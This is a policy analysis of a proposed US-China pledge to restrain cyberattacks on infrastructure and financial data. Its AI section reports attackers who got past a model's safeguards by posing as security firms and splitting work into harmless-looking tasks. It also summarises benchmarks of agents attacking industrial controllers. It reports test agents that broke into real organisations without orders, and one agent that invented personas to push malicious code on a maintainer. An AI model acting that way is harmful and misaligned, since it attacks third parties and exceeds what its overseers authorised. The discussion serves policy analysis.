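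No independent researchers appear to have confirmed any of these accounts. The charges of spying are still plausible, since spying on foreign governments is the NSA's job. It is much harder to judge whether American hackers have also prepared to shut down Chinese infrastructure.

### "What they do, we do too"

President Trump came close to confirming at least part of the Chinese complaint. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, reporters asked whether he had raised cybersecurity with Xi. Trump said he had, and that Xi had talked about American attacks in China. "You know, what they do, we do too," he added. CSIS called this a notable concession for a sitting president because it seemed to equate the two countries' conduct.

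It is unclear from Trump's remark whether he meant stealing files, leaving implants in power stations or both. American officials at least wanted to keep the option of leaving implants in 2015, when Sanger reported their worries about any rule against doing so in peacetime. The president's candour may even help efforts to agree a restraint pledge, because Cai Cuihong's condition that talks be reciprocal is easier to meet if Washington stops implying that only China has something to give up.

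According to CSIS, the sanctions that the Trump administration paused in December 2025 were for Salt Typhoon. The United States had therefore held back a penalty for the kind of spying it does itself, not for intrusions into water plants.

Beijing has not been as candid as Trump. In July 2026, after reports that the United States and Paraguay had found China-linked hackers in Paraguayan government systems, Lin said that China opposes hacking and combats it by law, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. using "cybersecurity" to smear China* (2026).

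### How firm the record is

Intruders got into the networks of American power and water companies and stayed there, in some cases for years. A victim has publicly described the intrusion, and private companies and government agencies have tracked the intruders. The American and allied governments agree that the intruders work for the Chinese state, but they have not published all their evidence.

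The purpose is inferred, but the inference is strong because neither spying nor extortion explains why anyone would spend ten months inside Littleton's utility. How Beijing would use the access, and who would order it, is far less certain.

The Geneva admission has only been alleged by unnamed Americans, and the attacks on the time centre and the Winter Games only by Chinese authorities. Trump's remark makes it almost certain that the US has done some hacking in China, but he did not say what kind. Neither government has publicly admitted to having an implant in the other's infrastructure, so negotiators could not expect either one to begin by listing the implants it would remove.

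## What does AI change, and should a pledge name it?

AI could have given Volt Typhoon's hackers little help when they entered Littleton's utility in 2023. Even in spring 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Two years later, a model took over a simulated company network without human help during the attack. The controllers that run pumps and circuit breakers are harder to attack, but AI agents have begun to succeed against those too in laboratories.

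### From a software flaw to a stopped pump

An attacker who wants to stop a city's pumps has to find a software flaw, get into the network, move towards the control systems, work out how the plant runs and cause a lasting effect. AI helps most in the early stages of such an attack.

An attacker looking for flaws needs to know little about a plant except what products it uses. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human steering. One, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), had gone unfixed for 27 years in an operating system used for firewalls, and let an attacker crash any machine they could connect to. Firewall flaws matter to utilities because Volt Typhoon often breaks in through them.

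Some programmers think Anthropic exaggerated. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used software curl, said Mythos had found one confirmed flaw of low severity in curl's 178,000 lines of code. He called the rollout "an amazingly successful marketing stunt", R&D World reported. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites other sceptics, who point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This offers little reassurance, because it means at least two companies could already build such a model.

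A Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in 2025 shows how much AI can speed up a break-in. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers chose about thirty targets, including financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an attack. A human then took two to ten minutes to review the work and approve the break-in.

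The hackers still had to check Claude's output, because it overstated its findings and sometimes included passwords that didn't work. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, based on the pace and volume of requests.

AISI measures how well models move through a network once inside. Its simulated corporate attack has 32 steps and would take a person about twenty hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and a newer version finished it in six of ten in May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. But nobody defends the simulated network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. A real utility might catch the intruder, though sensors at Littleton did so only after months.

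Utilities have traditionally had some protection because attackers need to understand the plant. An intruder who reaches the controls of an unfamiliar waterworks may see hundreds of numbered values without knowing which one runs a pump. A case in Mexico suggests that AI can help attackers work this out. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how an unknown hacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against a municipal water utility. Claude identified the link to the plant's control systems as a valuable target without being asked to look for one, according to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026). Claude then tried to log in and failed.

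A mostly Chinese team ran the most detailed test of the final stages, *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). They connected four commercial industrial controllers to simulated tanks and heaters. They gave AI agents a network connection to a controller, a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as keeping a tank too full for thirty seconds. The agents did not know how the controller communicated or which of its stored values mattered. Five models made 240 attempts, and 75 (31 percent) succeeded. At least one attempt succeeded against every combination of controller and process.

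In 98 of the attempts, the agent never read data from the controller. In another 62, it changed a relevant value but could not hold the process in the harmful state for long enough. When Zhou and colleagues gave the agents fuller readings from the process in a matched set of 90 attempts, the success rate among attempts that changed a relevant value rose from 44 to 64 percent. Plant data is therefore worth protecting, including the operating procedures that the hackers at Littleton were after.

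These results come from simulated plants with no operators watching, and the agents started with access that a real attacker would have to gain. AISI's industrial test, a seven-step attack on a simulated control system, has similar limits. Mythos Preview failed the test in April after getting stuck in the ordinary office computers. The newer version completed the attack in three of ten attempts in May. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt a known controller flaw to another device, but told Cybersecurity Dive that significant hurdles remained without human guidance.

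Zhou and colleagues conclude that attackers no longer need complete knowledge of a site in advance, because a capable agent can recover some of it during the attack. If this holds for real plants, a government could prepare a blackout in less time. Elizabeth Vish's rule against any presence in pump controls would then give less warning, since an intruder would have less reason to wait there for years.

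### What defenders gain

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to eleven large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than forty others that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more, including some in the power and water sectors, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access to newer models.

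These defenders can look for flaws before an attacker does, although they now find flaws faster than anyone can repair them. They can also rehearse for attacks. Anthropic reported that researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant in far less time than a human expert would have needed. If the laboratory publishes the tool's code, as it eventually hopes to do according to AFCEA's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, attackers could download it too.

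AI can also scan a utility's own network for badly configured machines and help staff investigate an intrusion, as British agencies advise in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. A scan might have found the unpatched firewall at Littleton, but someone would still have had to patch it.

Restricting access gives defenders a head start of uncertain length. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was about as good at hacking tasks as an American model released five months earlier. Once people have downloaded a model, its maker can't take it back or see what they do with it.

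Intelligence agencies want these models too. Axios reported in May that the NSA was already testing Mythos, and noted that neither government can easily call for restraint while both test what AI can do in an attack. An agreement that barred such tests would also bar much defensive work, because defenders find weaknesses by attacking their own systems.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

A restraint pledge assumes that someone decides to attack, but several AI agents broke into real systems in 2026 without orders. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had compromised real infrastructure, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that helped with the tests, had left them connected, according to SecurityBrief. The models treated three outside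 organisations as part of the exercise and got in by simple means such as exploiting weak passwords.

AISI had its own incident that month, after it deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

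AISI found no resulting harm, and it cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. Some agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by the intended route, but others broke the rules with correct instructions. Anthropic's own incidents led it to raise its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to its documentation for Mythos 5.1.

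None of these accounts involves a power grid, but the AISI incident should worry governments that leave implants in each other's networks, because an agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Similarly, RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time by building on another model's intrusion. A stray agent looking for a way into a power company might find access that the PLA or the NSA had left there, and the implant could then help cause a blackout that its owner never wanted.

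### What one government would owe the other

Suppose an American company's AI agent gets out of a test environment, reaches a substation near Shanghai and cuts the power. The US government did not order the attack or knowingly support it, so it has not breached UN norm 13(f). Under norm 13(h), it should respond to an appropriate Chinese request for help, but China would reasonably expect it to act before being asked.

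The American government should at least warn Beijing as soon as it learns what happened, make the company stop the agent, and pass on the records that Chinese engineers need. If the company was careless, Washington might also owe compensation. The same duties should apply when the agent belongs to an intelligence agency, and the government would then have a much weaker claim that the accident was beyond its control.

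A duty to warn does little good if the company hasn't noticed an incident. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, more than three months before the company announced it. AISI's agents misbehaved over about three days before an alert about unusual traffic exposed them. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Each government would therefore need to require precautions before a dangerous test begins, such as limits on internet access and monitoring that can block an agent while it runs. AISI is now introducing both.

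Governments would also need the power to enforce these precautions. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and researchers know most about frontier AI while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. Some Chinese experts ask why Washington presents itself as a leader on AI safety when it has no basic federal AI law. Their American counterparts reply that state laws and existing federal rules already apply, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. Either way, Beijing would want to know whether the American official it called in a crisis could order a company to shut down an agent within hours.

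Some help in containing an AI agent could come from the other country. Xiao writes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face. If the agent had been in a power grid, the operator might have had to decide within minutes whether to trust a rival country's model with the grid's controls.

### Four ways to write the promise

Negotiators could word the pledge in at least four ways. The differences show up in three versions of an attack that blacks out a city through one substation. In the first, a military officer carries out the attack without AI. In the second, the officer orders the attack, and AI finds the security flaw and writes the tools. In the third, an autonomous agent carries out the attack during a test, with no order from any government.

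| Wording | Officer, by hand | Officer, with AI help | Agent, without orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption of infrastructure by any means | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear, unless the text covers accidents |
| No AI-enabled attacks | Allowed | Forbidden | Unclear, unless the text covers accidents |
| A human must authorise any operation | Allowed | Allowed once the officer approves | Forbidden for a government's own agents |
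| States must restrain agents run from their territory | Not covered | Not covered | The state must take precautions, stop the agent and help |

A technology-neutral ban on disruption by any means gives the city the most protection from a deliberate attack, because residents lose power whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The ban needs a separate rule for accidents, in addition to Vish's rule for idle implants. If every blackout counted as a breach, a private company's mistake could put a government in violation, and neither government is likely to sign a pledge on those terms. If only intended blackouts counted, a government could order an attack and blame it on a runaway AI agent.

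A ban on AI-enabled attacks alone would still let the officer black out the city without AI. If he used AI, he would break the rule, but the victim would have trouble proving it because AI can direct ordinary hacking tools. In the Chinese campaign of 2025, the tools AI directed were overwhelmingly ordinary and publicly available. The two governments would also have to decide how much AI help makes an attack "AI-enabled". An officer who asked a model to correct one line of code has had AI help, but it would be odd if that line made an otherwise permitted blackout illegal.

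*SoK*, a 2026 review by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at Australia's national science agency, gives an example that makes an AI-enabled attack even harder to define. An adversary corrupts documents that a grid operator's AI assistant reads. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator follows the advice. The attacker may have used no AI, but the attack would not have worked without the victim's AI. A ban based on an attack's effects would cover this case without having to settle whose AI counts.

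Requiring human authorisation would reduce the risk of accidents, and it resembles what Bessent said the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen. But it would do little to stop deliberate attacks. The hackers in the 2025 campaign approved the break-ins, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of files to steal, so they would have met a loosely written version of the rule. A commander might also tell an AI agent to disrupt an enemy's supplies and let it choose which substation to attack. To prevent that, the rule should require a named person to approve the specific target and the intended effect. It should also state that approval never makes a forbidden attack acceptable.

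Duties to restrain agents would cover the accident that the other rules cover poorly. But "run from their territory" can be hard to apply, because an American model might run on a server in Singapore for a customer in Brazil, and a downloaded Chinese model might run anywhere. Each state could reasonably promise to control its own agencies, supervise companies within its reach and act when it learns of an escape, but it could not guarantee that agents built on its country's models would never attack a grid.

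A good practical argument for AI-specific wording is that the two governments are already talking about AI but have no working forum on limits for their own hackers. Before the Beijing summit in May, Geopolitechs suggested that Washington might eventually seek mutual restrictions on using frontier models against civilian infrastructure, loosely like the Obama-era understandings. Officials could add such a promise to talks that both presidents support. It would also address dangers that the 2015 norms barely anticipated, such as one operator attacking many utilities at once or an AI agent attacking without orders.

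Opponents can reply that a pledge limited to AI would seem to permit attacks made without it, including those the UN norm already covers. Naming AI could also draw the two sides into a dispute over access to models. Chinese experts quoted by Geopolitechs fear that joint evaluations could become a way to spy on Chinese AI companies, and the article predicts that Beijing would treat deep inspection of its models as a red line. Many Chinese analysts also suspect that American safety proposals are meant to slow China's technological rise. A pledge not to cut off power is harder to interpret that way, and an outage would be visible without inspecting any models.

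The opponents have the better case on the main promise, but the text can still mention AI. The governments could promise not to disrupt protected infrastructure "by any means, including AI", which would suit the current talks without exempting attacks done by hand. The requirement for human approval and the duties to restrain agents would go in separate clauses because they guard against different failures. The clause on stray agents would probably be the easiest to agree on, since neither government wants an accidental attack and neither would have to give up a weapon. If they sign that clause first, it should state that it does not permit deliberate attacks by people.

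## Which systems would count as protected infrastructure?

American and Chinese negotiators could agree quickly that a restraint pledge should protect water plants and power stations. They would have more trouble agreeing on a substation that feeds a naval base or a data centre that serves both hospitals and an army. When reports of an infrastructure deal appeared in 2015, the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith doubted that the two countries could define the term. He pointed out in *Don’t Get Too Excited About A US-China Arms Control Agreement for Cyber* (2015) that they organise public and private networks quite differently, and that much American military and intelligence traffic runs over private ones.

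### Two legal definitions

The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection*, which Congress enacted in October 2001, defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or national public health or safety. A plant that supplies one small town probably doesn't meet this definition, even if the town depends on it.

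Presidents have divided critical infrastructure into sectors that are much broader than the statutory definition. The latest directive to do so, President Biden's National Security Memorandum 22 of April 2024, kept the existing sixteen sectors, according to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. The Trump administration has mostly changed how the government works with operators. In March 2025 it ended the arrangements for confidential talks with companies and told agencies to pass most of the work to the states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security proposed a replacement framework in July 2026, according to Geller's *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (2026). There were still sixteen sectors in August 2026.

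China's term is "critical information infrastructure", meaning the networks and information systems behind important industries. That is close enough to the American idea for a promise about hacking, because a hacker reaches a dam through its network. China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). In the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 33 names seven fields and leaves the exact scope to the State Council, China's cabinet. The State Council's 2021 regulations, available in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), add the defence industry.

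| American sector | Chinese category | Named by |
|---|---|---|
| Communications; information technology | Public telecommunications and information services | Both |
| Energy | Energy | Both |
| Transportation systems | Transport | Both |
| Water and wastewater; dams | Water | Both |
| Financial services | Finance | Both |
| Government services and facilities | E-government | Both, though the American sector includes buildings |
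| Defense industrial base | Defence science, technology and industry | Both |
| Nuclear reactors, materials and waste | None; "energy" may cover power reactors | US only |
| Healthcare and public health; emergency services | None; "public services" may cover them | US only |
| Food and agriculture; chemicals; critical manufacturing; commercial facilities | None | US only |
| None | "Public services" as a general category | China only |

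The Chinese list is open-ended, so Beijing could still designate a hospital or a chemical plant. The translation also leaves it unclear whether the water category covers a city's drinking water. CSET translates the category as "water conservancy", which usually suggests dams, irrigation and flood control, so drinking water may belong under "public services" instead.

The two countries also define harm differently. The American test is based on what would happen if a system stopped working. The Chinese test also covers data leakage, so a database can qualify because its theft would hurt the country. In 2021 Chinese regulators reviewed the ride-hailing company DiDi under rules that then applied only to operators of critical information infrastructure. DigiChina's *After 5 Years, China's Cybersecurity Rules for Critical Infrastructure Come Into Focus* (2021) noted that this implied DiDi was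 such an operator. If a pledge used China's definition, it might bar American hackers from disabling a ride-hailing app. Beijing could also argue that copying the app's trip records had harmed protected infrastructure, which would bring espionage into a pledge meant to exclude it.

### Why the domestic lists make poor target lists

Both governments wrote their definitions to decide which operators should get duties or help. A Chinese operator must vet its security staff and assess its risks every year. An American company in a designated sector can get free incident response and threat intelligence (Johnson 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). If officials include too many companies in these definitions, they waste some money and paperwork. But if a pledge covers too much, it bars each military from attacking what it considers ordinary targets, and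 the military will resist the pledge or look for ways around it.

A list of protected infrastructure can grow very long. The US Department of Homeland Security's database of key assets went from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. The entries also varied in scope, since San Francisco listed its whole light rail system as one asset while New York listed subway stations separately. Auburn University (2025) argues that broadening the term "critical infrastructure" over thirty years has made it less useful for setting priorities.

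In 2007, Congress responded to the sprawling database by requiring a separate, classified list of the most important assets. According to the Congressional Research Service, that list had 1,404 entries in May 2021, 88 of them in the top tier. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA in the drivers seat over critical infrastructure* reports that Biden's memorandum ordered another non-public list, of "Systemically Important Entities". In China, sector regulators notify the operator and the police ministry of each designation. The 2021 regulations do not require them to tell the public, and bar officials from disclosing what they learn while protecting these systems.

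Neither American nor Chinese officers could therefore look up which of the other country's systems to avoid. Neither government is likely to share its list, because a list of a country's most vital systems would also help an attacker choose targets. The idea of critical infrastructure began as a way to choose targets. Between the world wars, American and British theorists speculated that bombers could win a war with few losses by hitting an enemy's industry, and Allied planners later looked for the few plants whose loss would cripple the rest of the Axis economies.

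Each country can also change its domestic list without the other's consent. A US president can add a sector by directive, and a Chinese regulator has three months to reconsider a designation after an operator reports a major change. If the pledge referred to domestic law, each government could enlarge the other's obligations whenever it liked. The UN norm has the same weakness, since each state decides which of its own systems are critical.

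China's Cybersecurity Law no longer limits penalties for foreign hackers to those who endanger critical information infrastructure. Since January, its provision on foreign offenders, now Article 77, has covered any foreign activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, and the police ministry can freeze assets if the consequences are serious. Beijing may have only wanted to impose sanctions more freely, but a negotiator who asked it to define protected systems narrowly would be asking for a distinction it recently removed from this provision.

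### Systems with two users

Congress has given the energy secretary emergency powers over both "defense-critical" and civilian electric infrastructure, so American officials know that some power lines matter especially to the military. But a single substation might supply both a naval base and a neighboring town of 40,000 people. A Chinese planner might want to cut the power to delay the ships, but the base probably has generators and most of the houses don't, so the blackout could hurt the town much more than the navy.

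A port can use the same cranes and scheduling software to unload grain one month and load army vehicles the next. A pledge could exempt the port whenever it handles military cargo, but an intruder planning to jam the cranes during a mobilisation would need access well before it began. A rule on access would therefore have to protect the port at all times or not at all. Article 38 of China's 2021 regulations complicates this choice because it directs the military to help protect civilian systems under the heading of "military-civil fusion". An American officer could cite that as evidence that a Chinese port's network is partly military.

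If carrying military traffic were enough to remove protection, almost no telephone network would be protected. Congress found in 2001 that the national security apparatus depends on the same telecommunications, energy and transport networks as private business. It would make more sense to forbid shutting down any public telephone network, regardless of who uses it, because most of the people who would lose emergency calls are civilians. Like most of the proposals, the pledge would not cover spying on the network.

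Neither country's list names cloud or AI data centres, though the American information technology sector and China's "information services" could include them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, wants Washington to designate AI as a separate sector that includes models, chips and data centres. A former homeland security official told Johnson that frontier models will be covered eventually, perhaps within an existing sector, and that the cloud and space industries have asked for the same status. Iranian drones have already struck Amazon data centres.

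Hospitals and banks rent computing power in data centres, which is a good reason to protect these buildings. But an army could train its hacking models in the same building, or run its attacks from there. If an AI agent on a server in Shanghai were opening circuit breakers in Ohio, American operators would want to disable that server at once, but a flat ban on disrupting data centres would forbid it. The pledge could allow a victim to stop the machines attacking it, provided that other customers keep their service. The victim would first have to give a warning through the incident channel if there is time. In a large cloud system, the victim might not be able to tell which machines are attacking it.

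### Whose infrastructure?

An undersea cable between California and Japan might belong to companies from several countries and lie mostly in waters that no state owns. A pledge about "each other's infrastructure" leaves the cable's status unclear. Hackers would probably target the computers on land that manage the cable, so the pledge could cover those at both ends. It would not cover a ship dragging its anchor across the cable, because that involves no hacking.

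China's Cybersecurity Law applies to networks *jìngnèi*, or "within the borders". According to a translator's note in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, Beijing regards Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as part of China but not as *jìngnèi*. A pledge that protected only what this law covers would leave out Hong Kong's banks and power stations, presumably unintentionally. The pledge should therefore name Hong Kong and Macao, as well as US territories such as Guam, where Volt Typhoon has already been found.

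Taiwan's grid is harder to classify. It is not an American system, and Chinese cybersecurity law does not cover it. Beijing would refuse any text that treated the grid as a foreign country's, and Washington could hardly list it as China's. But a pledge that omitted Taiwan would leave out the place where the two governments are most likely to clash.

Allied governments would also object if Washington accepted a pledge that covered only American territory. American bases in Japan depend on Japanese ports and power companies, so Chinese hackers could black out a Japanese city to slow the US Navy without breaking the pledge. The two governments could avoid naming Taiwan or deciding its status by promising not to cut off services to civilians "anywhere". Beijing might still claim that Taiwan is an internal matter, and the promise might not hold in a war over the island.

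### Sectors, named facilities or effects

Negotiators could define the protected class by sector, as Xiao suggests with her "protected categories". They might, for example, agree to leave all water and electricity systems alone. Even a municipal water plant that serves 10,000 people would qualify, and an officer would know before starting an operation that it was off limits. The same wording could ban implants as well as attacks. But the rule would also protect a substation that feeds a naval base, and both militaries would ask for an exception for systems that support armed forces. Much of the grid does, so a loosely written exception would remove most of the rule's protection.

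A short list of named facilities would be more exact. Each government might submit a hundred dams, hospitals and large water plants, about as many facilities as the American top tier contained in 2021. Nobody could then claim not to have known that a listed plant was protected. The small water plant would almost certainly not make the list, and an attacker could take its absence as permission. If Washington listed the substation, it would show Beijing that the substation matters, but omitting it would leave the town exposed. The list would also have to cover attacks through shared software and suppliers, because a hacker who broke into a supplier's management platform could shut down a listed plant without entering the plant's own network.

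The third option is to forbid operations that have certain effects on civilians, such as leaving a town without water, electricity or hospital care. The water plant would be protected because it supplies drinking water. An officer could cut the line from the substation to the base only if the town kept its power. The rule would also protect a cloud service that no regulator had designated, if hospitals could not treat patients without it. It would apply in the same way in Ohio, Hong Kong or Japan.

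Its weakness is that effects are hard to predict. Some American states told government auditors that they lacked the expertise to model what would happen if their own infrastructure failed. A foreign officer working from stolen diagrams would usually know less. The Department of Homeland Security has ranked assets by deaths, economic loss, length of mass evacuation and damage to national security, and negotiators could adapt the measures that concern civilians. However, a threshold of, say, 5,000 people without water for a day might encourage an attacker to aim for 4,000. A better rule would forbid an attack whenever the officer cannot tell whether a town will lose power.

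An effects rule does not cover an implant that has not yet had any effect, so the pledge probably needs two definitions. It could forbid any operation that might foreseeably cut civilians off from essential services and, following Vish's rule, separately forbid any presence in the control systems of a few named sectors. Water, hospitals and electricity would be the obvious candidates. The ban on presence would cover the shared substation but could exclude a line that supplies only the naval base.

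Electricity would be the hardest system for both militaries to include, because they would lose access to shared substations near each other's bases. If they refused to include it, a ban on presence that covered only water and hospitals would still protect the small water plant, but the town beside the base would have to rely on the effects rule.

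## Would narrower promises on financial data and nuclear systems be easier?

If Washington and Beijing cannot agree to protect whole power grids, they could start with narrower pledges. The two with the most developed drafts concern financial records and the networks that control nuclear weapons. The financial pledge looks easier to sign than a general one, partly because both governments already seem to do most of what it would require. A pledge on nuclear command could prevent much greater harm, but American experts who discussed one with Chinese counterparts mostly thought it unwise or unworkable.

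### Stolen, blocked and altered records

Suppose a city's water utility keeps its money at a regional bank. An intruder who copies the bank's records learns whom the utility pays but doesn't change its balance. An attacker who floods the bank's servers with traffic may stop the utility from paying its staff for an afternoon, but the money is still there when the servers recover. Changing the records is worse because the bank no longer knows how much money the utility has.

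*Toward a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data* (Maurer, Levite and Perkovich, 2017) describes real cases of all three. Hackers took contact details for over 80 million account holders from the American bank JPMorgan. In 2007, floods of traffic forced two major Estonian banks to suspend online banking and cut the banks off from their cash machines. The Carbanak gang, which robbed banks in nearly thirty countries, raised account balances and then transferred out the extra money, returning each balance to its original figure.

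Gradual tampering with financial data may be more dangerous than a sudden shutdown. Carnegie Endowment's *Protecting Financial Stability* quotes a 2017 MIT study whose participants pointed out that large institutions prepare for a shutdown. "Low and slow" corruption would be hard to spot, and a bank would keep copying the false figures into its backups. The longer this went on, the fewer clean copies the bank would have.

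The damage could also cross borders. If an intruder alters settlement records, which show the final transfers between banks, a bank in Hong Kong might believe it has received dollars and pay them out to a factory in Vietnam. When someone finds the error, the banks may be unable to undo every payment, because the law often treats settled payments as final. Other banks, unsure which of their own records are correct, may stop dealing with the affected bank. Maurer and colleagues compare this to the 2008 collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, whose effects spread in ways few people had foreseen. By contrast, they expect the effects of a blackout to stay mostly within one country or its neighbours.

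### The Carnegie draft

Maurer and colleagues' draft for the Carnegie Endowment would forbid states from doing, or knowingly supporting, anything that "intentionally manipulates the integrity of financial institutions' data and algorithms". It would cover an institution's stored data, including data on another company's cloud servers, and data in transit between banks. It would apply in both war and peace.

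It also omits the UN norm's reference to international law. This omission is useful because the law on data is unsettled. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), experts seem to agree that destroying data is not in itself a use of force under the UN Charter. The United States also counts things that sustain an enemy's war effort as lawful wartime targets, which could include banks. In January 2016 the US military destroyed a building in Mosul that held millions of dollars of Islamic State cash. Maurer and colleagues suggest that Washington could keep treating physical cash as a lawful target and still promise not to alter accounts.

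The draft's second clause requires a state to respond promptly when another state asks it to stop manipulation that comes from its territory, passes through its territory or is carried out by its citizens. A victim could then ask for help without first proving who was responsible, and a government that refused would be expected to explain why. But the duty applies only to "appropriate" requests and only as far as domestic law permits, so a reluctant government would have the same excuses it has under UN norm (h).

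Maurer and colleagues deliberately left espionage out of their proposed pledge. Governments read bank records to trace terrorist funds, money laundering and weapons smuggling, and few would sign a pledge that made them stop. The pledge would also allow breaking encryption to collect intelligence. But it would prohibit secretly installing software that could alter financial data. It would therefore ban some implants before anyone used them, which the UN norm does not clearly do.

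Two cases in the same paper suggest how hard that ban would be to apply. In 2012 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported finding Gauss, a virus that stole data from Lebanese banks. Kaspersky attributed it to the makers of Stuxnet, but researchers could not work out what one encrypted component was for. In 2010 the FBI found an intruder in the Nasdaq stock exchange's servers. The NSA at first thought the malware might be able to wipe the whole exchange, while the CIA later judged it less destructive. Investigators eventually concluded that the intruders were mainly stealing technology for Russia's own exchange. If American agencies could not agree on what the Nasdaq malware could do, they would struggle to show Beijing that a Chinese implant had violated the ban.

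The draft also leaves most limits on blocking access for later. Attacks that flood systems with traffic are common and temporary, and governments also block access to money when they impose sanctions. Maurer and colleagues wanted the Financial Stability Board, which monitors global financial risks for the G20 group of large economies, to study whether to protect some critical systems from blocking too.

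### What the G20 said, and what followed

On 18 March 2017, nine days before Carnegie published its draft, the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors warned that malicious use of information technology could "undermine security and confidence and endanger financial stability". The G20 includes the United States and China. They promised to make financial institutions more resilient and asked the Financial Stability Board to survey existing rules, but they did not promise that their own governments would not hack banks. Maurer and colleagues wanted G20 leaders to add that promise in July.

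The board published its survey in 2017, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *Promoting Global Financial Resilience Against Cyber Threats Through an Operational Collaboration Model*. In 2021, a policy brief from T20 Italy, part of a think tank network that advises the G20, still described governments' use of resilience measures as inconsistent. The brief listed norms against attacks on data integrity among the efforts so far, but the G20 does not appear to have followed with a promise of restraint.

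In 2018, just as the US–China trade war was starting, Maurer proposed the idea for the two countries in *The Case for Pragmatism and an Opportunity for Sino-US Leadership*. He expected both to eventually look for ways to mend ties, and thought protecting the financial system could be one.

### Does shared dependence enforce restraint?

The case for a financial pledge rests largely on self-interest. A country that corrupts a rival's bank records may damage its own banks, so it has a reason to keep the pledge even if nobody verifies compliance. Maurer and colleagues cite reports that the United States avoided cyberattacks on Saddam Hussein's financial systems, and also held back in exercises that simulated a conflict with China. They also cite Britain's economic warfare against Germany in 1914, which relied on British dominance of trade and finance. Britain abandoned it after three months because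 it was also hurting British businesses, workers and allies.

They also reviewed incidents from 2007 to 2016 and found no public evidence of a state manipulating financial records, apart from an attack that wiped files at South Korean banks, which Seoul blamed on North Korea. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because careful tampering might never come to light and the United States and China have not fought a war in which either would be strongly tempted to try it.

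Sanctions weaken the argument that a promise on financial data would be easier. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze Russian central bank reserves and disconnected large Russian banks from SWIFT, the main messaging network for international payments (Hilgenstock, 2024). The records remained accurate, but Russia could not use the money. The Carnegie draft would allow such a freeze but forbid the sanctioned country from hacking the records in retaliation. Beijing could object that this protects Washington's preferred financial weapon and bans one of the few ways to respond to it. A country already shut out of the financial system would also have less reason to protect it.

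A financial break would hurt both countries, though. ACTEC Foundation's *The Future of Financial Warfare* points out that isolating Iran or North Korea posed little risk to the world economy, whereas Russia and China are much more integrated into it. If the pledge also banned sanctions, Washington would almost certainly refuse to sign. A more realistic pledge would state that it does not restrict sanctions and that imposing them does not release either side from its commitments.

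China also has its own system for cross-border payments in renminbi. *Infrastructural Geoeconomics* treats the Chinese and Russian alternatives to SWIFT as a matter of relations between power blocs. The more business Chinese banks can do without SWIFT and the dollar, the less they would suffer from corrupted American records. But Chinese exporters would still need foreign customers with working banks, so a separate network reduces China's exposure without ending it. It also gives Beijing another system to protect. The pledge should cover that network too, which fits Maurer and colleagues' advice to consider protecting all states' financial institutions.

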